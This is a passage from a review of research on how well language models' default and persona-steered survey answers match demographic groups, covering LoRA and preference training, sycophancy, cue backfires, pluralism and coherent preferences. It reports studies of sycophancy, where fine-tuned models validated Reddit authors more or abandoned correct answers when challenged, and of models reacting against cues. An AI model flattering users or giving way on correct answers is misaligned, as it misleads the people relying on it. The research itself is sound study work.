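| Model | Accuracy, persona prompt | Accuracy, LoRA | Distance, persona prompt | Distance, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 48.1% | 0.266 | 0.288 |
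| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.3% | 46.8% | 0.272 | 0.318 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 38.9% | 47.9% | 0.233 | 0.306 |

Ordinary LoRA predicted individual answers much better but matched the groups' distributions worse. A model can gain accuracy by predicting the most common answer for everyone, so accuracy alone would have made the training look successful.

Cao and colleagues' method, PARADE, avoided the trade-off. It first trains a shared adapter on questions with randomly chosen answers, which teaches the survey format but no opinions. It then trains a separate adapter for each trait, such as being a woman or being over 65, and adds together the adapters for the traits that describe a given group. The distance fell to 0.172 for Llama and 0.176 for Qwen, and accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary LoRA.

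The separate adapters also require less training. Two sexes, four age groups, three levels of education and three countries make 72 combinations but need only 12 trait adapters. Adding the adapters works best if each trait shifts answers the same way regardless of the other traits. If age affected religious belief differently in China and the United States, the sum would miss part of the difference.

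Czolgowski and Iyasele tried a much smaller fix. They trained the Polish model Bielik-11B on 1,180 examples of the most common answers from the five personas it matched worst, all of them American. The distance for these five fell by 16.8 percent on average. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the distance was 0.365 before training, and a 16.8 percent reduction would leave it at about 0.30. After training, the five worst-matched personas were all elderly Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that fine-tuning redistributed the errors instead of removing them.

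### Unequal gains and changes in sycophancy

Training a model to match one group can also change its behaviour in conversations unrelated to that group. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters towards 13 American groups. They compared a one-line persona, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The training examples argued for each group's most common answers in OpinionQA, and groups being compared, such as men and women, had equal amounts of data.

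Direct preference optimisation brought the largest gains in agreement with the groups' most common answers. Every group gained on average. Democrats were ahead of Republicans before training and gained more, so the gap between them roughly doubled. Women gained about three times as much as men and overtook them.

The researchers then used seven measures to test sycophancy, or excessive agreement with or approval of the user. In some, the models responded to 200 Reddit posts by people the community judged to have behaved badly. In others, the models answered factual questions after a user suggested a wrong answer, or were challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The factual questions had no demographic content, and the researchers excluded posts that gave clear clues about the author's traits. The fine-tuned models had no persona in the prompt, so any change came from the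 training.

After preference training, models aligned with Republicans validated the Reddit authors less than before in all four cases, while models aligned with Democrats validated them more in three of four. The Democrat-aligned models also abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' style more than preference training did, making all 52 fine-tuned versions more direct by over a point on a five-point scale.

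Averaging the seven measures can hide such changes because they go in opposite directions. In nine of the 52 preference-trained models, the average shift was less than a quarter of a standard deviation, although at least one measure had moved by more than a full standard deviation.

Not all of this is sycophancy in the usual sense. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model trained on one group's views of family duty may judge a post about family duty differently, which changes its validation score without making it more eager to please. They also trained each version only once, so some differences between groups could come from chance in training. The results are still a good reason to test a steered model on more than how well it matches the group.

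### Separating the model's contribution from the data's

A test on new people is too easy if the model has already trained on the same questions, because it can repeat the answers it learned. Li and colleagues' test has this weakness. Zhao and colleagues held back 265 questions, though these came from the same polls as the training questions and so shared their topics. Czolgowski and Iyasele kept an entire topic out of training. Their model learned from answers about politics, work and family, and they tested it on one question, how important God is in the respondent's life. This test is stricter, but one question can't show how well the training carries over in general.

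Zhao and colleagues also checked whether training taught the models about the right group. On held-out questions where the groups' most common answers differed, they counted how often a model chose its own group's answer and how often it chose another group's.

| Steering method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One-line persona | 30.2% | 28.2% |
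| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The second figure fell slightly, so the models had learned something specific to each group that carried over to new questions. If preference training had only taught them which answers are popular with everyone, both figures would have risen.

These methods can also be tested on people and groups missing from the training data. For each new respondent, Li and colleagues fitted a vector to some of that person's answers. Accuracy was 39 to 41 percent with one answer, 47 to 49 percent with five and 53 to 59 percent with 100, so the network could predict new people's answers but needed many of their opinions first. PARADE can combine familiar traits in new ways, but it has no adapter for a country absent from training. A test on new combinations is therefore easier than one on an entirely new group.

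The last control gives the same data to a program without a language model. Li and colleagues' method already allows this, because multiplying a person's vector by a question's vector predicts the answer. The language model adds something only if it beats that prediction or can answer questions that have no vector. Bang and colleagues also cite Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), who found that a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model of how variables move together, matched the best simulated respondents.

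Bang and colleagues ran two controls of this kind on CEK. One was a program that drew answers at random from each party's real distribution. Its correlation error was 1.97, lower than Gemma's 2.64 with plain profiles. But its answers had almost no consistency, so it was not a good simulation either. A low correlation error is therefore not enough to show that a simulation is good.

The other control added the invented departures to the plain profiles' answers by arithmetic, without describing them to the model. At 90 percent of human reliability, this lowered Qwen's error from 2.51 to 1.74, about 90 percent of the improvement from the full personas. Qwen's gain therefore came mostly from giving people stable differences, which a few lines of code can do. For Gemma, the arithmetic lowered the error only from 2.51 to 2.46, while the full personas lowered it to 1.70, so nearly all of the gain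 came from the model's use of the written descriptions.

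## What steering results change about a finding of default divergence

Steering results can change the explanation for a default divergence and the choice of remedy, but not its size, because the prompts that measure default answers name no group. If a model gives a group's answers accurately after a prompt that contains only the group's name, it already has information about that group's views, so a lack of information is unlikely to be why its default answers differ from the group's.

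### Four combinations of default and steering

A model's default answers are close to a group's if they score almost as well as a second sample of the group's members would, and clearly better than uniform answers. Steered answers have to meet the same standard to count as faithful. The simulated groups must also differ from each other, and vary internally, about as much as the real ones do, because a caricature of a group can still score well.

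| Default and steering | What the results support | What they leave open | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near default, faithful steering | The answers match the group with or without its name in the prompt | Whether the model responds to group names at all | None for this group, but test a group far from the default |
| Near default, unfaithful steering | The default matches the group, and naming the group makes the match worse | Whether another prompt would preserve the match | Leave the group's name out, or describe its views |
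| Far default, faithful steering | The model can give the group's answers but doesn't do so by default | What happens when a user gives no sign of belonging to the group | A persona prompt where the group is known, and a change to the default elsewhere |
| Far default, unfaithful steering | Neither the default nor the tested prompts reproduce the group's answers | Why steering failed, and whether another method would work | Find the cause before choosing a repair, and survey the group in the meantime |

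A model that ignores group names can still seem to represent a group well if that group's views are close to the model's default answers. In the invented example, a model that answers 10/20/30/40 to every prompt scores 1 with group B, whether or not the prompt mentions the group, but only 0.67 when told to answer as a member of group A. A steering test therefore needs at least one group whose views the default answers match poorly.

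A model's default opinions can be close to a group's even if the model misrepresents that group when asked to answer as a member. Auditors can easily miss this, since they have little reason to steer towards a group that the default already matches. But it matters to users. Occhipinti and colleagues found that naming minority groups moved instruction-tuned models' ratings away from those groups' ratings, so a person who mentions belonging to a group could get a less representative answer than one who says nothing.

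The same model can fall into different rows for different groups, topics and readouts, so a single verdict on its steerability will usually hide some of these differences.

### Applying the table to groups A and B

The invented model's default scored 0.80 with group A and 0.47 with group B, and its answers under persona prompts scored 0.70 with both. Wu and Bodhwani propose a measure that compares the default and the steered answers with the same human data:

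**gain for a group = distance from the group's answers by default − distance from the group's answers when steered**

With the normalised Wasserstein distance, the gain is 0.53 − 0.30 = 0.23 for group B and 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 for group A. A positive gain means that the answers moved closer to the group's and not just away from the default, though they may still not match the group's. Steering closed about 44 percent of the distance to group B.

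Both groups belong in the last row of the table, even though their scores are now equal. The model responds to the groups' names and picks out each group's most common answer, but the averages of the simulated groups are 2.8 apart, compared with 1.0 for the real groups. The model caricatures both groups, so the equal scores don't show that it can represent B.

The result in this row also depends on how the model's views are measured, since the same model's stated percentages for group B scored 0.95. Drawing simulated answers from those percentages is therefore a more promising fix than giving the model more information about group B.

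### What good steering rebuts

Suppose a better persona prompt produced 12/20/30/38 for group B, which would score 0.98. This would rebut the claim that the model can't represent group B, at least for this question and readout. The default would still be 70/20/10/0, so the default divergence would be unchanged. Members of group B who asked the question without mentioning their group would never receive option 4, although 40 percent of the group chose it.

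A successful steering result would still help a developer choose a remedy. Remedies such as training the model on more text about group B would look pointless, because they would add information the model can already use. The developer would need to change what the model does when the prompt names no group, or find out more about the user before answering. This reasoning applies only if the successful prompt didn't supply the group's answers.

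Wu and Bodhwani recommend also testing questions on which the groups hardly differ. Suppose groups A and B both split evenly over whether a street should have more parking. Naming the group should then barely change the model's answers. If the model places the two groups at opposite ends of the scale, it shows a disagreement that doesn't exist. Its success on a divisive question might then come from a tendency to exaggerate differences between groups, which happens to give the right answer when the groups are far apart.

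### Why poor steering doesn't reveal a fixed preference

Steering can fail for reasons other than a default preference too strong for the prompt to override. A program that picks letters at random, for example, can't be steered even though it has no preference. A model may also represent the group's views inaccurately, answer contrary to the prompt, or fail only in the multiple-choice format.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, first released in February 2026) gives clear examples of models reacting against the prompt. Models chose between two options under three conditions: without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with a matching cue favouring the other. The main task was to choose which of two groups of one to ten people to save from death. The groups compared were men and women, young and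 old people, poor and rich people, left- and right-handed people, and Americans and Nigerians.

The seven kinds of cue tested included a user's stated preference, a claimed survey result, a rumour, a role ("You are a poor person") and three examples that favoured one group. The models were GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and large Llama and Qwen models. A cue changed the choice rate by 15 percentage points on average, while repeating the test without a cue changed it by 1.1 points.

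On this task, 17.7 percent of the statistically significant effects were backfires, where the cue made the model choose the favoured group less often. The rate was 75 percent for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 3.1 percent for DeepSeek without reasoning, and zero for DeepSeek with reasoning.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.2, without reasoning, three more realistic decisions in a small pilot. The figures show how often the model put the named group first.

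| Decision and group | No cue | Cue favouring the other group | Cue favouring this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire evacuation: residents of a wealthier area | 14% | 33% | 48% |
| Visa processing: applicants affiliated with a Christian parish | 89% | 98% | 11% |
| Emergency care: patients arriving on foot | 47% | 88% | 81% |

In the visa case, the other group's applicants were affiliated with an Islamic cultural centre, and the cue stated which group the office had usually put first. Steering failed in both directions, but a single sentence reduced the 89 percent default to 11 percent. An auditor who recorded only the failures might mistake the default for a fixed preference.

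The pilot tested only one kind of cue per decision, so its exact percentages may not carry over to other wordings. In the main experiments, when models with reasoning enabled moved against a cue, their written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination. They may have treated a sentence favouring one religion, for example, as an attempt to make them discriminate, and overcorrected.

These results don't rule out firm preferences in other models or on other questions. An auditor would have stronger evidence of a firm preference if a model gave the same answer across rewordings, different askers, free-text responses, and opposing personas and examples, while still recognising which answer each persona called for. Even then, the evidence would cover only the ways the auditor had tried to change the answer.

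### A neutral default can hide unequal responses

A model with an even default can still respond unequally to different groups. In the emergency-care case, GPT-5.2 by default chose almost evenly between patients arriving on foot and by private ambulance. Both cues moved it towards the patients on foot, even though one described the chief of emergency medicine as preferring to treat the ambulance patients first.

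Blandfort and colleagues measure how much a model responds to a cue by the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option. For options A and B:

**response to a cue for A = log-odds of choosing A with the cue − log-odds of choosing A without it**

**asymmetry = response to a cue for B − response to a cue for A**

If the asymmetry is zero, the model responds equally to both cues. A positive value means that it moves more easily towards B. In the emergency-care case, the response was 1.57 to the cue for patients on foot and −2.11 to the cue for ambulance patients, which means the second cue moved the model in the opposite direction from the one intended.

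Grok 4.1 Fast gave the most striking result on gender. Without reasoning or a cue, it saved men and women at rates statistically indistinguishable from 50 percent. Telling the model that it was male didn't change this, but telling it that it was female made it save women in 99 percent of cases, a shift of about 4.6 in log-odds. A test of the default alone would have found no gender bias.

This was an extreme case, but asymmetry was common. Among combinations of model, group and cue that had a neutral default, 44 percent showed a statistically significant asymmetry on the life-saving task, and 39 percent did on an adapted version of BBQ, a benchmark in which models choose between two people in ambiguous situations. Correcting for the large number of tests lowered these figures to 43 and 29 percent. On DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral decisions, the figure was 9 percent before the correction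 and 3 percent after it.

"Neutral" meant that the researchers couldn't detect a departure from 50 percent, so a small bias could have gone undetected. Stricter definitions gave similar results. Across all three tasks, the strength of the default preference explained only about 16 percent of the variation in the size of the asymmetry, so auditors can't reliably estimate one from the other.

The audit doesn't compare any of these answers with human answers. Women might be more likely than men to favour saving women, in which case an accurate model should respond unequally to the two roles. A figure of 99 percent looks exaggerated, but only a survey with the same question could show by how much. Most of the other cues state what somebody wants, so they test how a model responds to pressure rather than how well it represents a group.

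Unequal responses to steering can also be welcome, as when models move away from a stereotype more easily than further towards it. On BBQ questions that asked who had a negative trait, models chose the low-income person 68 percent of the time on average. Cues towards the high-income person lowered this to 49 percent, while cues towards the low-income person raised it only to 71 percent. Blandfort and colleagues therefore treat asymmetry as something to examine case by case, and describe their audit as a probe of choices, not a measurement of a model's values.

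A model's default opinions can diverge equally from the views of two groups, yet the model can represent one group much better than the other when prompted to represent each. An auditor needs to steer the model towards each group separately, even if its default opinions favour neither.

### Does the default matter if users can override it?

On one view, the default matters most because most requests name no group. Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response to a subjective question, including a refusal, conveys an opinion that can affect what the user later believes. Dierking and colleagues add that a default can show in how an answer is framed, such as which views it mentions, so users may not notice they are getting one side.

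How much this matters depends on how often users state a group or viewpoint. If p is the share of opinion questions that do so, the average score for a group's members is:

**average score = (1 − p) × default score + p × steered score**

For group B, perfect steering would raise the average from 0.47 to only 0.52 if p were 10 percent, but to 0.73 if p were 50 percent. Dierking and colleagues state that in most deployments nobody tells the model which principle applies, but they don't measure how often this happens. The distinction between the two kinds of request also isn't sharp, because a request that names no group can still tell the model a good deal about the user. Blandfort and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2026), who found that giving a model a user's history or a memory-like profile can increase its agreement with that user.

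The best reply is that no default can suit everyone, because Groups A and B disagree too much for one set of answers to match both. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general-purpose assistant should match, and point out that many open-ended questions have no survey data to match. A finding of default divergence shows which groups are far from the default, but not whose answers should replace it.

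The opposing position is that steerability matters and a default is only a fallback. Dierking and colleagues argue that a narrow default can be useful when the model lacks context, provided that the model drops it once the user's needs become clear. If steering were perfect, personalisation would only require finding out who the user was and what they wanted.

But even when users can override a default, those whose views are furthest from it have to realise that the answer leaves out their view, and then know how to ask for it. People closer to the default get a roughly familiar answer without this extra work. Dierking and colleagues themselves regard steerability as necessary but insufficient, because a model also has to identify which perspective applies and weigh it against other considerations.

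Sorensen and colleagues treat steerability as one of three kinds of pluralism, so one need not choose between the two positions. The other two are distributional and Overton pluralism. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together, and is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.

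Steerable pluralism suits a user who has stated a viewpoint, and distributional pluralism suits a simulated survey. If someone asks a contested question without stating a viewpoint, a distributionally pluralistic model would give them a single view at random, even if its answers matched the population perfectly overall. An Overton-pluralistic answer would show that person the alternatives without the model first having to ask which group they belong to.

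Existing models may already present several views in one answer. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training mostly removes irrelevant and unhelpful material and combines the content of several base-model answers into one longer response. On this account, much of the apparent loss of variety is a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. A multiple-choice test would miss this shift because it accepts only one option, which is another reason to check a default divergence in free text. However, a two-sided answer can still give one side the better arguments.

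For questions where the default remains one-sided, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training a single small model to present several perspectives itself. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with models for different communities and used another model to summarise their output. Dierking and colleagues instead train a model towards a target mix of views across many prompts, so it doesn't have to change its position each time someone repeats the same question.

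Wu and Bodhwani suggest two measures for an Overton-pluralistic answer. Coverage is the share of the views people support that appear in the answer. Validity is the share of the views in the answer that people support. If people support four views and an answer presents two of them plus one that people don't support, its coverage is 50 percent and its validity is 67 percent. Validity matters because a model can raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, including ones that hardly anyone holds.

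Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and listing a widely held view beside a marginal one can make them look equally well supported. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but note that models struggled to do this as of 2024. Wu and Bodhwani's review found no eligible study that measured this kind of pluralism separately for countries or for groups within a population. An answer that seems balanced to the public as a whole may therefore omit the views most common in group B.

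### Characters and coherent preferences

Shanahan and colleagues (2023) and Kovač and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to the idea of a default opinion. They hold that models play characters and have no single opinion. On this view, the default is one character among many, and a persona prompt asks for another. Santurkar and colleagues take a related view, that a model's answers reflect the opinions of the people involved in its design.

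The objection that a model only plays characters is a good reason not to write that it "believes" an answer it chose. But the default divergence remains, because most users get the answers the model gives when the prompt names no person or group, and those answers are measurably closer to some groups' views than to others'. A model with no opinions of its own may also play some characters badly. For example, it could misrepresent Republican voters' views on gun control.

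Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue nearly the opposite, that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the choices into a probability that the model prefers one state to the other.

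They then tested whether a single ranking could explain these probabilities. Their statistical model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x), which measures how strongly the language model favours it, and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent choices:

**P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )**

Φ turns the standardised difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities one unit apart and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 84 percent of the time.

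The rankings fitted larger models better. One sign was that larger models had fewer cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices among three outcomes would form a cycle 25 percent of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the preferences aren't just isolated opinions repeated from the training data.

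This is good evidence that the choices form a pattern under the tested prompts, but a persona's choices can be coherent too. If the same model produced one consistent ranking as a progressive and a different one as a conservative, both rankings would pass the test, and neither would show that the model had a single underlying set of values. Blandfort and colleagues found that one sentence often changed a model's choices considerably, which gives some reason to expect the ranking to shift. However, they didn't test whether the choices remained free of cycles after a cue. Fitting a separate ranking under each persona would test this.

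Coherence also doesn't show how well a default represents a group. Suppose a group has three equally large parts, which rank three outcomes as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Each member's ranking is coherent, but two thirds of the group prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. A model that reproduced those shares would look incoherent in this test. A model with one stable ranking may closely resemble an individual but still represent a divided group badly.

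### Simulating a group and asking it

Agnew and colleagues (2024) hold the last position, that simulating a group is no substitute for asking it. This applies even when steering works. Wu and Bodhwani's distinction between a persona and a respondent supports part of the argument. A persona may be plausible, but it is invented rather than sampled, and generating many different personas doesn't show how common each kind of person is. A simulation that matches last year's survey can still miss a change of opinion this year, which researchers can detect only by asking people again.

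When a council consults its residents, they can reject its questions, raise a concern that nobody had listed, or change their minds after hearing from each other. They would lose these opportunities if the council relied on a model instead, even if the model predicted their votes correctly.

Defenders of simulation can reply that many of its uses don't replace anyone's voice. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using a distributionally pluralistic model to try out survey questions before putting them to people. Testing twenty versions of a question on a model could cheaply reveal confusing wording, and real respondents would still answer the final version. Surveys have weaknesses too, since people can choose only among the options offered and estimates for small groups are uncertain. The reply works well for preparing research, but much less well for a claim about what a group wants or a decision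 that the group has a right to take part in.

### Wording that fits the evidence

An audit can avoid most of these mistakes by describing what it measured before interpreting it.

| Measurement | Wording it supports | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| A low default score with group B | "When the prompt named no group, the model's answers were far from group B's." | "The model opposes group B's views." |
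| A higher score under a persona prompt | "Naming group B moved the answers closer to group B's." | "The model can represent group B." |
| Faithful steering | "With this prompt and readout, the model reproduced group B's answers to these questions." | "The default divergence has disappeared." |
| Failed steering | "None of the prompts we tried reproduced group B's answers." | "The model can't represent group B" or "The model has a fixed preference." |
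| Accurate stated percentages | "The model accurately estimated how group B answered." | "The model can replace respondents from group B." |
| An even default choice rate | "Without a cue, the model chose both options about equally often." | "The model is unbiased." |

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting such claims. A study should state its aim, which people it compared the model with and how it sampled them, how it collected their answers and the model's, and which measure tests the claim. For subgroup results, it should also give the number of respondents and the uncertainty.

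For the invented example, an accurate summary would be:

When the prompt named no group, the model's answers scored 0.80 for similarity to group A's and 0.47 for similarity to group B's. Uniform answers would score 0.83 with both. With one persona prompt for each group, both scores were 0.70. Naming the group therefore moved the answers towards group B's but away from group A's, and made the difference between the groups' averages 2.8 times as large as in the survey. These results come from the token probabilities for one question, and we did not test whether the model would represent either group better with other prompts.
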